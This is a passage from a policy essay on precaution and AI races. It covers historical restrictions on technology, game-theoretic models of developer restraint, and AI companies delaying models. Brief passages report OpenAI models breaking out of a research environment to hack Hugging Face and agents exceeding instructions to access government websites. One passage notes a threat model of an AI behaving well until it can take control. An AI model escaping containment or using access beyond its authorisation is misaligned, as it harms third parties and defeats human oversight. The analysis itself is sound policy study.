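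The restriction is easier to see in the Philippines. Regulators issued a growing permit in July 2021, and the Court of Appeals revoked it in April 2024, according to PhilRice (2024), the government institute that held the permit. The court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the environmental effects. The Rio Declaration uses the same phrase, but to say that doubt is no excuse for postponing protection. The court's ban was still in force in December 2025 while the Supreme Court reviewed it, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Meanwhile, Philippine farmers were growing modified corn on 741,000 hectares.

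The Philippines had already halved childhood vitamin A deficiency with conventional nutrition programmes, so the ban probably does less harm there than it would in a country where such programmes reach few children.

### Drug approval

In American drug law, one accident led to a good rule and another to a more doubtful one. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people. Congress responded by requiring companies to show their drugs were safe before selling them. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), used that rule to hold up thalidomide because the safety evidence was too thin. The drug caused birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide but only a handful in the United States.

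Congress tightened the law again in 1962, after the thalidomide scandal abroad. Companies now also had to prove that their drugs worked. This requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and misleading advertising since 1959, but his bill lacked the votes to pass until the scandal.

The number of new drugs then fell sharply. Stanford University course notes cite the economist Sam Peltzman's counts of drugs with new active ingredients, which averaged 42 a year between 1951 and 1962 and 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman's model of the earlier drug market predicted 41 a year without the law, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020). In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman compared the value of the missing drugs with the money that patients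 no longer wasted on useless ones. He found a net loss as large as a 5 to 10 percent tax on all drug purchases.

A model based on the 1950s predicts too many drugs for later years if discoveries were getting harder to make, and they do seem to have been. A later comparison found that the productivity of drug research fell about threefold in Britain and about sixfold in America during the 1960s, so the law probably accounts for only some of the American decline.

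Sales figures give some reason to doubt another possible defense of the law, that most of the missing drugs were worthless. New drugs made up 20 percent of prescription drug sales around 1961 and only 5.5 percent ten years later. However, sales are a poor measure of medical value, because good advertising can sell a bad drug.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers. Typical review times fell from about two years to one. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the harm, based on drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, was 56,000 years. Philipson and Sun valued the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and put the cost of reduced safety at no more than $16.6 billion.

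The life-years saved are converted from economic gains, not counted from patients who survived, so they are less certain than they look. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues also found in 2008 that drugs approved just before the FDA's new deadlines were more likely to run into safety problems later. Even so, the reform suggests that much of the earlier waiting had protected nobody, since the FDA worked faster while keeping its formal standard of proof.

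David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said in August 2026 that a regulator for AI would be like the DMV, the American offices that license drivers, and would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, answers that restaurants and carmakers thrive under safety rules. But drug companies also thrived after 1962 while patients lost useful medicines, so an industry's success is weak evidence that its rules do little harm. The 1992 reform is a better answer to Sacks, because it shows that a government can shorten a queue by paying for more staff.

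### Gene therapy

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had an inherited liver disorder that he controlled with diet and drugs. In September 1999, researchers injected him with a virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene, and he died four days later from a massive immune reaction. The FDA suspended the university's gene therapy trials, and investors and researchers became wary of the field. The FDA first approved a gene therapy for an inherited disease in December 2017.

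The accident explains at most part of the 18 years. A review for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had found in 1995 that no trial had clearly shown a benefit. From 2002, several children in a French trial developed leukaemia because the virus had inserted its gene in a dangerous place. Researchers would have needed better viruses even if Gelsinger had not died, and some of those viruses came from the laboratory of James Wilson, who had led the Pennsylvania trial.

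The rules that could have saved Gelsinger already existed, so stricter enforcement would have done more good than another rule. The trial's limit on blood ammonia should have excluded him on the day of the injection. The researchers had not promptly told the FDA about serious side effects in earlier patients, and the consent form left out the deaths of monkeys that had received a similar treatment. Researchers at other institutions had also failed to report problems. When the NIH asked those using this type of virus for their records, they reported 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which they had previously disclosed.

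### Recombinant DNA

Genetic engineers adopted rules before any accident. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until an international meeting could discuss the risks. Berg's group worried about bacteria that could resist antibiotics, make toxins or carry genes from tumour viruses.

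About 140 people attended that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, in California. They replaced the pause with safety levels that were stricter for experiments with greater possible danger, and kept a ban on only a few experiments. For riskier work, they called for sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In June 1976 the NIH turned these ideas into binding rules for the scientists it funded.

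Researchers then tested their fears. In one experiment they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. These mice were much less likely to become infected than mice given the virus itself. The NIH loosened its rules at the end of 1978 and several times after that, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

The industry grew quickly under these rules. Genentech, founded in 1976, got bacteria to make human insulin in 1978, and the FDA approved the insulin in 1982. Cambridge, Massachusetts, briefly banned the riskier experiments in 1976 and then passed its own safety law, but still became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

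Nobody can say whether the field would have grown even faster without rules, but they did hinder some scientists. A Harvard team racing to produce insulin had to take its work to a biological weapons laboratory in England, because few places met the strictest safety level, and contamination then ruined the experiment. Genentech used artificial DNA, which the strict rules did not cover. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, later regretted signing. Since the feared dangers turned out to be small, the episode is better evidence of how small the burden of caution can be than of how many lives it saves.

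### Aviation

Early airlines wanted regulation because passengers were afraid to fly. In 1926 Congress gave the Commerce Department power to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate crashes. American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers that year and 173,000 in 1929. The rules explain only some of this growth, because government airmail contracts and Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic also helped.

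Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's chance of dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Over roughly the same period, the number of passengers per year grew from about 300 million to more than four billion. Better engines and navigation explain part of the improvement, but investigators also published the causes of crashes, and regulators made other airlines fix the same faults.

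Britain's experience with the Comet, the first jet airliner, is relevant to concerns about losing a technological lead. The Comet entered service in 1952, and two of them broke apart in the air in early 1954 because repeated pressurisation had cracked the metal. Its maker, de Havilland, had tested for this, but on a fuselage section that an earlier test had accidentally strengthened. Investigators found the fault by repeatedly filling a whole aircraft with water under pressure. A rule requiring such a test before 1952 would probably have revealed the fault.

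The redesigned Comet began crossing the Atlantic in October 1958, the same month as the Boeing 707, which was larger and faster. The 707 might have outsold the Comet anyway, but Britain lost four years of its lead to an accident that more thorough testing could have prevented.

Boeing also lost far more time and money after launching the 737 MAX than it had saved beforehand. It sold the plane with software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and American regulators had left much of the safety review to Boeing's own employees. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, regulators grounded the plane for 20 months in the United States, which cost Boeing around $20 billion.

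### What made some restrictions cheap

| Restriction | Time limit | How officials revised it | What it covered | What people used instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German reactor closures | None | Kept the last three reactors open a few months longer | Every reactor | Coal power and imports |
| Ban on Golden Rice in the Philippines | None | Supreme Court review still open in December 2025 | One crop | Nutrition programmes |
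| American drug approval after 1962 | None | Added reviewers from 1992 | Every new drug | Older drugs, or nothing |
| Pause on recombinant DNA | 7 months | Replaced it with rules, then relaxed those | A few kinds of experiment | Other experiments |
| Aircraft certification | None | Changed the rules after accidents | Each new design | Aircraft already in service |

An end date for a restriction helps most when nobody yet knows how large the danger is. Berg's group could ask for a pause because the group also promised a meeting to reconsider the pause, and scientists did not have to win a political fight to start work again. Germany set no date for reconsidering its decision to close its nuclear reactors, which are hard to reopen.

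Aircraft certification is a permanent requirement, but it causes fairly little disruption because it covers one design at a time, and airlines can keep flying older aircraft while regulators examine a new one. The 1962 drug law was also permanent, but patients whose disease has no treatment have no older product to use while they wait.

The substitute also has to be safe. Germans barely noticed the loss of nuclear electricity because coal plants replaced it, but the switch to coal caused deaths. Similarly, a close substitute could make an AI restriction more harmful if users switch to a model with weaker safeguards. A hold on a new model is least harmful when users can keep working with the same developer's previous model, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026.

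### Where AI differs

AI changes much faster than any of these technologies. Almost two years passed between Berg's letter and the NIH rules, and another two and a half before the first major revision. Frontier developers now replace their models within months, so a regulator working at the NIH's pace would still be writing rules for a model after most people had stopped using it.

Recalling an AI model is also harder than recalling an aircraft. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of its second crash, but nobody can withdraw the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

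The most serious difference between AI and these earlier technologies is that a single AI accident could cause human extinction. Aviation became safe partly because investigators could learn from thousands of crashes and apply the lessons to later flights. Humanity survived the worst accident of every technology discussed here, so their history can show the drawbacks of caution but not how much caution is worth when it might prevent extinction.

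Smaller failures can still provide warnings, as the one at Davis-Besse would have if the operators at Three Mile Island had heard about it. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and added new controls. Reporting rules could spread the lessons of such incidents to every developer. These rules would help much less against a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take control, because there might be no smaller failure to report.

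## How one developer's restraint can raise or lower total risk

According to the displacement argument, restraint in AI will let something more dangerous fill the gap, as happened when Germany switched from nuclear power to coal. Simple arithmetic shows when the argument would be right.

### Two developers

Suppose a careful developer and a reckless one are both trying to build the first very powerful AI, and only the first such system can cause a catastrophe. The careful developer finishes first with probability q, and its system then causes a catastrophe with probability c. Otherwise the reckless developer finishes first, and its system causes a catastrophe with a higher probability, r. The total risk is

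qc + (1 − q)r.

If the careful developer spends more time on safety, its own risk falls from c to c′, but its chance of finishing first also falls, from q to q′. The total risk goes down only if

q′(r − c′) > q(r − c).

Each side of this inequality is the chance that the careful developer finishes first, multiplied by how much that lowers the risk. Suppose r is 20 percent, c falls from 10 to 5 percent, and q is 70 percent. The total risk starts at 13 percent, and restraint lowers it if q′ stays above about 47 percent. The total falls to 11 percent if q′ is 60 percent and rises to 14 percent if q′ is 40 percent.

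The more reckless the rival, the less of its lead the careful developer can lose before its restraint raises total risk. If r is 50 percent, q′ has to stay above 62 percent for restraint to lower the total, but if r is 12 percent, q′ can fall as low as 20 percent. If the two developers are equally dangerous at the start, any restraint lowers total risk, because the rival is no worse than the careful developer was. The displacement argument therefore holds only if the rival is more dangerous than the careful developer was before it showed restraint.

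The probabilities can include harm from AI that works as its developer intended. For example, someone who fears that an unaccountable government would use AI to dominate other countries can include that danger in r.

Assuming that only the first system matters strengthens the displacement argument. If each developer's system could cause a catastrophe regardless of which came first, the careful developer would lower the total risk from 28 to 24 percent by halving its system's risk, no matter how late it finished. The order would matter again if the first developer to finish could use its AI to protect everyone from the other's.

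### When the rival reacts

The inequality also treats the rival's risk, r, as fixed, but a rival may become more or less careful in response to the other developer's restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that advanced AI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety, which tempts any developer under pressure to cut corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human participants developed AI less safely when they fell behind. If companies behave the same way, a leader that slows down makes its rival safer, because the rival is less far behind. If r drops from 20 to 16 percent, the careful developer's break-even chance of finishing first drops from 47 to 27 percent. If r drops to 13 percent, restraint cannot raise the total risk even if the careful developer is certain to lose.

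The rival might instead see an opening and take more risks. If r rises to 25 percent, the break-even chance rises to 60 percent.

A careful developer that speeds up can provoke the same reaction. Suppose it raises its chance of finishing first from 70 to 90 percent by accepting a 12 percent risk instead of 10. Total risk falls from 13 to 12.8 percent if the rival does nothing, but rises to 13.3 percent if the rival cuts precautions until its own risk is 25 percent.

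### Competing by cutting precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much risk competing teams would choose to take. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

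A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all the teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se, so the cut gains it εse/μ. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore

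1 − μ/(en),

or zero if μ is at least en. More teams and more enmity both make disaster likelier.

Knowing more about capability also tends to increase the danger. With μ at 2, the formulas for the different cases give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
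| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to s − Δ. This is worthwhile only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), the value of letting the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. At an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 10 percent with a lead of 0.9 and 80 percent with a lead of 0.2.

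More teams can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues do not analyse unilateral restraint, but their assumptions can be used to work out an example. Suppose two teams compete with μ and enmity both set to 1, and neither knows its own or the other's capability. Each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Now one team publicly commits to full safety. If its rival changes nothing, the rival wins seven times out of eight, and the risk falls to 44 percent. But the rival can now be safer and still be likely to win, so its best response is to raise its own safety to about 0.82, which lowers the total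 risk to 12 percent.

Restraint works well here because the teams start out equally careful. The displacement argument assumes that one team is more careful than the other, but believing it can also change how they behave. In the same example, the risk of disaster is zero if enmity is 0.5 and 50 percent if enmity is 1, which means each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Persuading both teams of this therefore makes a disaster much more likely.

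### Competing on speed

Gan's work on the timing of pauses assumed a single developer, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several competing laboratories. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to building stronger models. Arriving early improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all of them.

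For three racing laboratories, he keeps the forecasters' figures from his earlier work, which are an 18-month period and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the shared rule that best serves the laboratories' joint interests, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. Even a shared rule that could delay the finish by at most 12 months would reduce the chance to 47 percent.

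The gap is large because a racing laboratory requires 33 times as much extra safety before it accepts another month of delay. Most of this comes from competition for the prize, and the rest from impatience for profits and disregard for the danger to other laboratories. In this model, the risk is lower with fewer competitors, at 53 percent for two laboratories and 81 percent for four.

One laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown and may even speed up. When a laboratory slows slightly, its rivals' odds of winning improve. If the prize is most of what they hope to gain, they have less left to win by racing, so they slow down too. With three laboratories, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory would be worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less than that.

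Safety spending can also reduce risk less than intended. If every laboratory had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, each would raise its spending on stronger models from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk would fall only to about 54 percent. For similar reasons, Gan expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence will not slow the race. The accord, which six leading AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

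He finds one unusual way to end the contest without such a limit. If every laboratory immediately published its discoveries about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what the laboratories publish.

### How far two firms go before stopping

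In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what would have to be true for rivals to stop.

In the model, two firms improve their technology at the same steady pace until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While the leading firm is still advancing, there is some chance each year of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning profits.

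If each firm can see at once when the other stops, neither will go past the point where it would want to stop even if it believed its rival's technology would stay where it was. From that point on, the percentage gain in profit from further progress is no greater than the yearly rate of disaster. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. Both firms will go at least as far as a monopolist would, because a firm with a competitor has at least as much reason to continue.

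In one example, taking the unit of time as a year, progress raises a firm's profit by 30 percent a year without competition, and pulling ahead of an equal rival adds another 50 percent a year. The disaster rate starts at 0.2 a year and keeps rising. Without competition, the firms stop advancing after about a year, when the rate reaches 0.3 and they have run a 22 percent total risk of disaster. With competition, the leading firm stops after 1.9 to 3.5 years, and the total risk is 44 to 78 percent.

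A firm that stops before the upper limit hands the lead to its rival, which continues for a while. But the rival has no reason to pass the limit, and it may stop sooner because it no longer has a close competitor. The firm that stopped first loses profits and position, but the danger is no greater than if both had gone to the limit. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that the two firms' technology is equally dangerous.

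### Slow news and mistrust

Stopping is harder for a firm when its rival is slow to find out. Until the rival does, the firm that stopped falls behind while the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster, meaning that neither would gain by changing course alone.

Fudenberg and Koh give another example in which racing leads to disaster after one year on average. Racing forever is an equilibrium there only if a firm takes more than 15 years, on average, to learn that its rival has stopped. If firms learn sooner than that, both eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so they go somewhat past the upper limit. This overshoot shrinks towards zero as the time firms take to learn gets shorter.

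Mistrust does more damage. Suppose each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops, whatever the consequences. The outcome then depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to be rational. If news takes two years on average, the same example has three zones:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Rational firms always race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop together at once or race until disaster, but neither will stop first |
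| Above 17% | Stopping first pays if the rival would otherwise hold out, so two rational firms rarely race forever |

If there is a 50 percent chance that the rival is rational, the chance that two rational firms both race forever is at most about 4 percent. The firms need so little trust because they value racing forever only about 12 percent as much as stopping together.

If two firms barely trust each other, a modest improvement in monitoring can make stopping harder, even though a larger one can make it easier. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. If news that one has stopped takes more than 2.3 years to reach the other, they can still agree to stop together, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, waiting is safe enough to be tempting, so each firm waits for the other and neither stops.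 If it takes less than seven months, a firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow quickly.

Critics of unilateral restraint have in mind a rival that never stops. In this model, a firm that is certain it faces such a rival keeps racing. Racing earns the firm more until the disaster but protects nobody, because the danger depends only on how far the leading firm has gone. To justify racing on safety grounds, a critic must also argue that a careful leader would be less dangerous, as in the two-developer example.

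The model also assumes that the danger ends when development stops, whereas Gan's earlier work treated running a powerful model as risky in itself. Fudenberg and Koh find that under that assumption, a severe but constant danger does not stop the race, because firms that may lose everything anyway have little to protect. If firms could restart after stopping, the threat of restarting could help enforce an early stop or keep both firms racing past the limit.

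### When everyone shares the catastrophe

Both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's main model stop sooner when the danger is greater. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that greater danger may not have this effect on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every kind of mental work people can.

Two players are each deciding whether to deploy AGI first. Deploying costs I, the AGI is worth V, and it is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a loss of D. In the simplest version, whoever comes second gets none of the benefits. The payoffs are

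first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Going first is therefore better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose π is 80 percent, I is 10, V is 100 and D is 1,000. Going first is worth −130 and coming second is worth −200, so each player rushes to deploy, even though both would get zero if neither deployed. They deploy as soon as the AGI is worth 12.5. A player with no rival would wait until it was worth 262.5, and a planner who counted both players' losses would wait until 512.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 262.5 the "suicide region". If D were ten times larger, the region would extend to 2,512.5, and the players would still deploy at 12.5.

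Nuclear deterrence works differently. A country that does not strike first can stay safe as long as its enemy does not strike either, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to hold back.

However, the catastrophe drops out of the calculation only because Tan assumes that the rival will deploy if the first player does not. If the rival instead deploys with probability z, and otherwise nobody does, waiting is worth −200z, which is better than −130 when z is below 65 percent. If D is 10,000, waiting is better when z is below 96.5 percent. So a larger catastrophe does deter a player who thinks the rival might also hold back. Tan also discusses a 2025 RAND model of the choice developers face before a race begins, in which mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

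More rivals make it more likely that at least one will deploy. If five rivals each independently have a 20 percent chance of deploying, the chance that at least one does is 67 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls this the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone.

Tan also models the displacement argument. A player who thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has an extra incentive to go first, equal to D multiplied by the difference in safety. If the player estimates its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent, this incentive is worth 100 in the first example. That is more than the 70 it would gain from the AGI itself, so it would deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing to it. The incentive grows with D, so the players most afraid of catastrophe have the strongest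 reason to hurry. Two developers can both have this incentive if each believes the other's AGI is less safe.

On this account, a small accident that made everyone more afraid could speed up the race. Tan suggests changing the payoffs instead, either by making developers forfeit a large deposit if they deploy without a safety certificate or by sharing the benefits. In the example, developers would wait as long as the planner only if the loser received about 49 percent of the benefits.

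### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think their country must race often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that it is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races.

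The analysis starts with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind and revises them in three steps. The payoff numbers show only how a country ranks the outcomes.

| Payoffs to one country | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
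| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers include loss of control, misuse and a preventive war by a country that fears losing the race. Research on making AI follow its developers' intentions would not by itself prevent misuse or war. A small lead also may not let anyone dominate, because rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage the computers that run it. The winner might need to be many steps ahead.

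These arguments do not by themselves produce a stag hunt. With the payoffs in the second row, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs in the third row, racing is never worse for a country than holding back, and it is better if the country's rival races. Only the gains from cooperation make holding back the better choice when a rival also holds back. Those gains depend on agreements that countries can check and enforce, so two countries that held back without such agreements would not receive all of them.

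The argument could be stronger, though, if it counted the danger created when one country races alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the payoff when both countries race because racing makes a catastrophe more likely. They reduce the payoff for racing alone only because that country may fail to dominate, even though it also neglects safety. If the added danger brought that payoff down to 2, the game would be a stag hunt even without the gains from cooperation. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether winning alone is better than a world in which nobody races.

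Hassabis's remark suggests that he would prefer to hold back if everyone else did, as in a stag hunt. Amodei's doubt about enforcement suggests that he expects some developer to prefer racing while the others hold back. If even one important developer has that preference, the others cannot rely on trust.

In a stag hunt, the right choice depends on how likely the rival is to race. If the numbers in the last row were exact, holding back would be better as long as that chance was below two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. In 2025 they saw no real race, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced AI. Trump's September 2026 remark about winning AI gives other governments more reason to think the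 United States is racing.

### When the displacement argument holds

A critic who opposes restraint by one developer has to show that the developer would lose too much of its lead to a sufficiently dangerous rival. Gan's model roughly converts lead time into chances of winning, using his estimate that a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. At that rate, the careful developer's 70 percent chance of winning in the first example corresponds to a lead of about 11 months.

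The table shows how much time this developer can give up before its restraint raises the total risk. As before, restraint cuts the developer's own risk from 10 to 5 percent.

| Rival's initial risk | Rival does not react | Rival's risk falls by a fifth | Rival's risk rises by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 30 months | Any amount | 16 months |
| 20% | 13 months | 24 months | 7 months |
| 50% | 5 months | 11 months | Less than 1 month |

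The displacement argument is strong in the bottom right of the table, where the rival is very dangerous and takes more risks when given an opening. In that case, a pause of a few weeks could do more harm than good. The argument is weak in the top row, where people would still be safer even if the careful developer fell well behind its rival.

The figures would be less favourable to restraint if a small lead decided the contest. If a year's head start multiplied the odds of winning by 6.25 instead of 2.5, every duration in the table would be half as long. The figures would be more favourable if the extra time reduced the careful developer's risk by more than half. If the pause did not make the careful developer safer, losing any of its lead to a more dangerous rival would raise the total risk unless the rival became safer.

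An agreement that binds both developers avoids most of this problem. If it halved both developers' risks in the first example without changing their chances of winning, the total risk would fall from 13 to 6.5 percent.

A developer acting alone will find its rival's risk the hardest number to estimate, and has an interest in overestimating it. A company that believes its rival's risk is 50 percent will think it can spare only five months. If the true figure is 12 percent, it could have spared 30 months.

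## What happened when AI companies held back

How much a developer can slow down without losing its lead depends on how fast its rivals catch up. Several AI companies have held something back since 2019, which provides some evidence of that speed. Most delayed a release but kept training new models, which loses a company customers and publicity but slows its technical progress little. OpenAI's pauses in training in 2026 and Anthropic's postponement of its next model are closer to what critics of unilateral restraint have in mind.

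### Three cases before 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible English, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published larger versions in May and August and the full one on 5 November, nearly nine months after the announcement.

In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put their own copy of the full GPT-2 model online, after training it with about $50,000 of cloud computing. The same month, Nvidia announced a model more than five times as large. Others built the model anyway, as the displacement argument predicts, but nobody took OpenAI's place. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. The early copies apparently did little harm, since OpenAI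 said in November 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Google lost much more by being cautious. In May 2021 it unveiled LaMDA, a model built for conversation, but the only public access it offered was a limited demonstration app in 2022. Executives worried about false or offensive answers and about the company's reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it reached an estimated 100 million users within two months. Google opened its rival chatbot, Bard, to the public 16 weeks after ChatGPT's release. It did not clearly move ahead on most public benchmarks until it released Gemini 3 in November 2025.

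This is the clearest case so far of an AI company holding back and losing its lead to another, although Google feared embarrassment more than catastrophe, and the new leader answered to the same American courts and regulators. A smaller episode fits the critics' argument better. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two of LaMDA's engineers, left Google in 2021 after it refused to release their chatbot. They founded Character.AI, which families later sued over harm to teenagers.

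Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it, partly to avoid speeding up competition. The release of ChatGPT started that competition a few months later anyway. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4, and OpenAI kept most of the consumer market. Anthropic later recovered, and in November 2026 it completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

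### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to about 50 organisations, most of which make or maintain important software. The model had found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Ordinary customers got a comparable Claude model nine weeks later, when Fable 5 came out in June.

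OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. Britain's AI Security Institute found the model about as good as Mythos Preview at hacking tasks. The restriction may therefore have given defenders a head start of a few weeks instead of two months, although GPT-5.5's safeguards also hindered attackers.

Anthropic does not seem to have lost business by withholding the model. By September it had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was "beating OpenAI at its own game", as Karpf puts it. Withholding the model may even have advertised its strength. It also got governments' attention. Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office, responded to Mythos by calling for a German AI safety institute. But the model's hacking skills might have alarmed her just as much if Anthropic had released it to everyone.

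### OpenAI's slowdown and two pauses

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on its next model, Astra. The company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training and moved resources to safety work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the evidence about Astra and the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

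By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model at the critical level. The company's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added safeguards and released Astra soon afterwards.

Astra was on sale by 11 September, at most five weeks after the slowdown began. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra left OpenAI short of computing power, so the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. The shortage suggests that OpenAI had not lost its customers to faster rivals.

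OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models again on 20 September, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. On 28 September it delayed an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI worried about unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Training resumed on 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains frontier models without live internet access.

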